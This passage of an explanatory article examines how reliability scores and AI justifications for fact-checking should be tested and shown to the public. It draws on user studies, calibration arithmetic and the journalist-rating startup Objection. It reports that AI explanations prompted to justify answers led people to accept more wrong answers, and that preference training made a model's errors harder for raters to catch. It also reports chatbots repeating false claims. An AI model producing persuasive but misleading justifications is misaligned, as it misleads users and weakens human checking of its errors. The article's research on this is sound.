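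Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have only an explanation. They had 162 participants check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could read the full article, one saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and one saw an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

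| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Average time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

The figures for right and wrong answers follow from the first two rows and the 70:30 mix. If *r* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones, then:

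answers accepted = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

correct decisions = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between people who saw the article, the passages or an AI explanation. But those who saw the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those who had the article. They made up for much of this by accepting nearly all the right answers, which helps enough only while most answers are right. If half the answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, accuracy would be about 82% with the article or the passages and 69% with the explanation.

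The explanations were persuasive partly because of how the researchers produced them. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But the researchers had prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", although it still sometimes disputed wrong answers. A model with neutral instructions would probably have caught more errors. However, TRACE's second model has much the same task, since it must justify a finished score.

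People who saw the passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, perhaps because three passages didn't always contain enough information to confirm a complex answer. For simple answers, such as a place, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an explanation. Like lists and summaries, many claims that people want to check have several parts, any of which could be wrong.

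### Satisfaction is not accuracy

Chandra and colleagues, who developed TRACE, built a prototype search engine and surveyed 53 people from university communities, mostly students, about the scores and justifications. Of these, 84% said the reliability score helped them judge whether information might be misleading, and 81% were more confident when they saw both the score and the justification. The justifications made it easier for 87% to understand why a claim could be unreliable.

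The survey had no control group and didn't test whether anyone's judgements became more accurate. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they measured satisfaction rather than effectiveness. The answers are still useful to a developer who wants to know whether people would like such a tool.

Users' ratings of a tool can't show that it helps them, because they can rate a misleading tool just as highly. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the group given AI explanations rated its supporting information the most useful, at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the group given passages and 4.1 in the group given the article. The group with AI explanations also put the most trust in the AI that had produced the answers, and missed the most errors. Higher confidence isn't evidence of better judgement either. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations made readers more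 confident but no better at recognising right answers.

A proper test of TRACE would include articles that it scores wrongly. One group of participants would see only the article, a second would also see the score, and a third would see the article, the score and the justification. If the justification helped, the third group would follow fewer of the wrong scores than the second, while still following most of the right ones.

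### When does a justification help?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure for this, which they call error verifiability. They split a model's answers into right and wrong ones, then split each group by whether a rater judged the answer correctly without seeing the justification. This gives four groups. The measure is the average, over the four groups, of the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification:

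error verifiability = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) / 4

The equal weights prevent a rater from scoring well just by trusting a good model. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer decides correctly 90% of the time. But that person scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, so the measure is 0.5, no better than guessing.

In a small experiment, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each condition had 152 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance. But the justifications didn't give these students much they couldn't work out themselves.

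Justifications greatly helped weaker judges. Three AI raters that had to decide immediately were right 55% of the time without a justification and 85% with one. When the raters could reason before deciding, they reached 85% without a justification. A justification can therefore substitute for reasoning that a judge hasn't done, provided the judge can follow it and notice a mistake.

The team used AI raters for the rest of its tests. More accurate models tended to have lower error verifiability, mainly because raters were worse at recognising these models' wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions. But training can also make errors harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues tested one small model before and after preference optimisation, a stage of training that favours the responses people prefer. They looked at its wrong answers to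 school arithmetic problems that raters had accepted when shown no justification. The model's justifications led raters to recognise 72% of these errors before preference optimisation and 60% afterwards.

Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help, and neither did adding wording that matched the model's confidence. The second result seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues, who found that such wording helped people. The studies used different tasks, and AI raters may respond to hedging differently from people, so it is still unclear whether the wording helps human readers.

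Information from outside the original justification did help. For mathematics, the model compared its answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to reveal any inconsistencies. For factual questions, the rewritten justification included the results of an external fact-check. The second method comes close to telling the rater the answer, but the result fits the experiments with people. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants could compare an explanation with the documents it was based on, and explanations didn't make them significantly more likely to accept errors. In Irons and colleagues' study, participants who had only the explanation accepted most of the wrong answers.

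A justification is most likely to help when it points to something specific that a reader can check and might not have thought of. A tool might give the Canberra claim a score of 95% with the justification "Canberra has overtaken Sydney in population, according to the latest census." This is false, but a reader can look up the census and catch the error. If the justification were "The claim is consistent with reliable sources", the reader would have nothing to look up.

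## How should a score be shown to the public?

Developers with a well-tested score still have to decide what to show the public. They can print 73%, write "probably true", show a range or give no score. They also choose where to put the evidence and whether to add advice. Researchers have tested some of these choices much more thoroughly than others.

### An exact number or a band?

A model's scores bunch together and vary between runs, so 73% looks more precise than it is. A band such as "70–80%" avoids this, but it exaggerates differences at its edges, because 69% and 71% fall in different bands.

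Another problem with TRACE's bands is the gaps between them. Chandra and colleagues tell readers that 0.1–0.3 is low, 0.4–0.6 is middling and 0.7–1.0 is high, but some of the labels their own method produces, such as 0.36 and 0.63, fall between these bands. The team tested the model with different bands, which meet at 0.4 and 0.7.

Rounding the score to the nearest 5 or 10 avoids most of these problems. If developers prefer bands, they can also show what share of earlier claims in each band turned out to be true.

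### A number or words?

Numbers are precise, but people often misread probabilities and tend to find words more natural. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research and reports an experiment on expressing uncertainty in words. In 2023, the researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions each. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine, though the researchers had taken them from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half the answers were wrong. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

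| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy, while the smaller gain from general hedges could be due to chance. People without the AI were the most accurate, but they probably would not have been if the AI had been right more often.

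Hedges also have a cost, because they make people doubt right answers. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. A hedge therefore helps overall if:

share of hedged answers that are wrong > 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) = 26%

For general hedges, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2, so at least 43% of the hedged answers would have to be wrong for the gain to outweigh the loss. Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so a tool that hedges mostly when it is likely to be wrong should do better.

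First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges. Developers who choose the most popular display might therefore reject the one that helps most.

This experiment used a 2023 search engine and hedges that carried no information. Steyvers and colleagues got better results with wording that matched the model's confidence, and the certainty percentages that Warren and colleagues showed people may also have helped. Neither study compared numbers with words for the same claims, so they support showing uncertainty but don't establish which format is better. A tool can use both, as in "probably false (20%)".

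### An interval?

Chandra and colleagues suggest adding confidence intervals to future versions of TRACE, but they would first have to decide what the interval describes. If a score is a probability, an interval of 60–80% measures uncertainty about whether 70% is the right probability, which is different from uncertainty about the claim.

Part of that doubt comes from having few test claims. In the earlier example, 30 of the 40 claims that scored 90% were true, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60–86%. If 300 of 400 had been true, the interval would be about 71–79%. Developers could also show the range of scores from repeated runs, but that range will be zero if the model makes the same mistake every time.

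Even experts misinterpret error bars, according to research that Kim and colleagues cite. They also cite an experiment on house prices in which showing a model's uncertainty as a set of dots made people slow down and think more analytically. For a fact-checking tool, a simple count may be enough, such as "Of 40 earlier claims with this score, 30 were true," which gives both the share and the sample size.

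### Refusing to score

Some claims, like the one about the unnamed senator and the flat earth, have no sensible score. For these, a tool can leave out the number and give the reason, such as missing context, a lack of evidence or conflicting evidence.

AI chatbots have moved in the opposite direction. In August 2024, the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit declined to answer 31% of prompts about false claims in the news. A year later they declined none, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025). If these are all shares of the same prompts, the 31-point drop in refusals was matched by a 17-point rise in repeated falsehoods and a 14-point rise in other answers, presumably mostly corrections.

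The end of refusals may not be the only cause, since the chatbots also began searching the web, where propagandists plant material for them to find. Newer results vary. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. But *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

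### Evidence before or after the verdict?

Veracity shows the score and the advice on sharing above the model's reasoning, so a reader in a hurry can stop before reaching the reasoning.

Links to sources may not do much to change this. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31–35%. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. Developers could show the decisive passage above the score, so that readers see it without clicking. The experiment didn't vary the order, so this suggestion is a reasonable guess.

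### Date and scope

The right score for a claim can change within days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports finding 39 major errors in chatbots' answers about false claims over five months. For instance, most of the models it asked identified an AI-generated image of an aeroplane window as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles.

The charity has since started a public benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its team asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. They assessed whether the answers were accurate, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent, and balanced on civic topics. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information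 as current, and others applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it.

A score should come with the date of the latest search and the place it applies to. For example, the claim that prescriptions are free is true in Scotland, but many patients in England pay a charge.

### Veracity's 60% threshold

Curtis and colleagues don't explain why Veracity recommends sharing only claims that score above 60%, but the threshold implies a trade-off. Suppose that sharing a true claim does 1 unit of good, sharing a false one does *h* units of harm, and not sharing does neither. If the score is a calibrated probability *p*, the expected value of sharing is:

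value = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

This is zero when *h* = *p* / (1 − *p*). At 60%, *h* = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the rule treats sharing a falsehood as 1.5 times as bad as sharing a truth is good. Other values of *h* lead to other thresholds:

| Harm of sharing a falsehood, relative to the good of sharing a truth | Share only above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

A ratio of 1.5 might suit football gossip, but it seems low for a claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy. One threshold for every topic can't reflect this difference.

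The advice also depends on calibration. Suppose users share 100 claims that score just above 60%, and sharing a falsehood is 1.5 times as bad as sharing a truth is good. If 60 of the claims are true, the good and the harm cancel out (60 − 40 × 1.5 = 0). If only 40 are true, the harm outweighs the good (40 − 60 × 1.5 = −50), and users would have done better to share none of them. The advice would then make sense only if sharing a falsehood were at most two-thirds as bad as sharing a truth is good.

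A change in the base rate can make a calibrated score misleading. If a score is calibrated on a collection in which half the claims are true, but only 31% of the claims that users enter are true, a claim scored at 60% has about a 40% chance of being true. To keep the same trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, the developers would have to raise a 60% threshold to about 77%. Without a calibration test, nobody can tell whether the 60% threshold is too low, too high or about right.

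### When can readers "generally trust" a page?

Chandra and colleagues tell readers they "can generally trust" content that scores 0.7 or more but should "remain critically engaged". In the most relevant test result, 91% of the texts TRACE placed in the top band belonged there, and none had a low label.

But "belonged there" only means that the text had a high label, and a false story from a respected outlet would have one too. The tests on fact-checkers' verdicts used a cutoff of 0.5, so they also don't show how many claims scoring at least 0.7 were true.

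The 91% also depends on the mix of texts. It matches the team's other figures if the three bands are equally common. If 10% of the pages that readers see should get a high score, 60% a middling one and 30% a low one, the same error rates would make only 62% of the high scores correct. Chandra and colleagues' published figures also conflict. They report an overall accuracy of 84%, but 92%, 85% and 97% within the three bands, and an overall figure can't be lower than all three.

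To justify the advice, the team would need fact-checkers to examine a random sample of high-scoring pages without seeing the scores. If they found no serious errors in 60 pages, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of high-scoring pages contain one. TRACE's training data covers 21 subject areas, so checking each one this way would take at least 1,260 pages, and more if any errors turned up. The team would also have to show that the advice improves readers' judgements.

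### When the score is about a person

A wrong score can mislead readers, and if it rates a named person, it can also damage that person's reputation. Objection, a startup that uses AI to judge disputed media claims, planned to score journalists. Its founder, the lawyer Aron D'Souza, led the lawsuit that bankrupted the news site Gawker. The billionaire Peter Thiel funded that lawsuit and also backs Objection.

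According to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media* (2026), Objection launched on April 15, 2026, and charged at least $2,000 to challenge a claim. It notified the claim's author, who could respond. Its software and human investigators, some of them former intelligence officers, then collected evidence for an "AI tribunal". Objection published the verdict even if the author declined to take part.

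Objection's *Understanding the Verdict Categories* lists three outcomes: True, False and Indeterminable. "False" covers both false and misleading claims, so half-truths have no separate category. A False verdict also lowers the journalist's "Honor Index", a numerical rating.

Objection published verdicts, at least one of them with a percentage. The first two were on cases the company had created itself to show how the service worked, the British magazine Spear's reports. By late April, Objection had published no Honor Index scores for real journalists, according to Oligarch Watch's critical newsletter article *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* (2026). It is unclear whether any appeared before the site went offline in late May.

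One of Objection's models rejected, with 89% confidence, the conspiracy theory that Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, is a man. A reader who takes that figure as a probability will conclude that a baseless rumour has an 11% chance of being true. Publishing a score can therefore harm someone even when the verdict is in their favour.

D'Souza, Objection's founder, argues that most people can't afford to challenge false reporting in court, and that a service costing a few thousand dollars gives them a remedy. He told SAN that human judges are overworked and fallible, while AI can process large amounts of evidence and apply rules consistently without getting tired or hungry. Objection promised to publish the evidence and full reasoning behind each verdict. On anonymous sources, D'Souza told Ward-Brennan in *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel* (2026) that information nobody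 can replicate isn't trustworthy, so Objection rates it "as low as a rumour". He has suggested that journalists could reveal a source's identity to the AI and receive a certificate that it had verified the source.

Salon (2026) compares the service to frivolous defamation suits and notes that competitors, political allies or strangers could file complaints, even if the article wasn't about them. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told SAN that AI systems reflect the priorities of the people who build them, and warned of the burden on whistleblowers and journalists. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the service a recipe for "sending mobs to harass journalists".

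D'Souza is right that lawsuits are expensive, and published reasoning is better than a bare verdict, but consistency doesn't make a verdict correct. The Honor Index had a more basic flaw, which was that it combined accuracy with other things. Ward-Brennan reports that the ratings would penalise anonymous sources, emotive language, clickbait and politicised language, all of which can appear in a true story. The *Washington Post*'s Watergate reporting would have lost points because it relied on an anonymous source. Objection's sample scorecard also took points off journalists who didn't take part in its investigations, though taking part has no bearing on whether their articles are true.

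The score would also depend on how often a journalist's articles are challenged. Suppose the tribunal is right 90% of the time and two journalists publish only accurate articles. If wealthy subjects challenge 20 articles by one journalist and none by the other, the first can expect two to be wrongly ruled false. The other 18 verdicts might make up for this, but they might not if the journalist also loses points for refusing to take part.

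D'Souza told Parmar (2026, *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*) that the company took the site down to rebuild it for customers who wanted more complex investigations and would pay more. The notice on the site cited "feedback". Neither statement shows that the criticism caused the shutdown.

### What should come with a published score?

A reader needs to know what the score measures, how the developers tested it, how well it works on the topic in question and how to challenge it. Here is an invented example for the claim that new bus lanes have made the average commute 40% shorter:

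| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | 5% |
| What it measures | The probability that every part of the claim is true |
| Test data | 3,000 claims that fact-checkers judged from January to June 2026, 35% of them true, with Half True counted as false |
| Calibration on this topic | Of 120 transport claims that scored 0–10%, 7 were true |
| Date and scope | Evidence available on December 3, 2026, about this city only |
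| How to contest it | A free form, a reply from an editor within seven days and a public record of changes |

Calibration should be reported separately for each topic because errors in different topics can cancel out in an overall figure. Suppose 100 sports claims and 50 health claims each score 80%, and 90 of the sports claims and 30 of the health claims are true. Overall, 120 of the 150 claims are true, which is exactly 80%, but the score is 10 points too low for sports and 20 points too high for health.

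Outsiders should be able to check the test data. Full Fact publishes its questions, benchmark answers and analysis. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, is releasing the code and data for its benchmark of how chatbots answer citizens' questions. But models may then learn the published answers in training.

A process for contesting a score has to end in a decision. Veracity lets users rate an analysis from one to five stars, add tags and leave a comment. This feedback can help its developers improve the tool, but it doesn't guarantee an answer to someone who thinks a score is wrong. Objection did offer a decision, but charged at least $2,000. A fairer process would be free, wouldn't penalise anyone for not taking part, and would have a person review the evidence instead of running the same model again. If the score changes, the page should show the old score, the new one and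 the reason for the change, because people may already have shared the first version.
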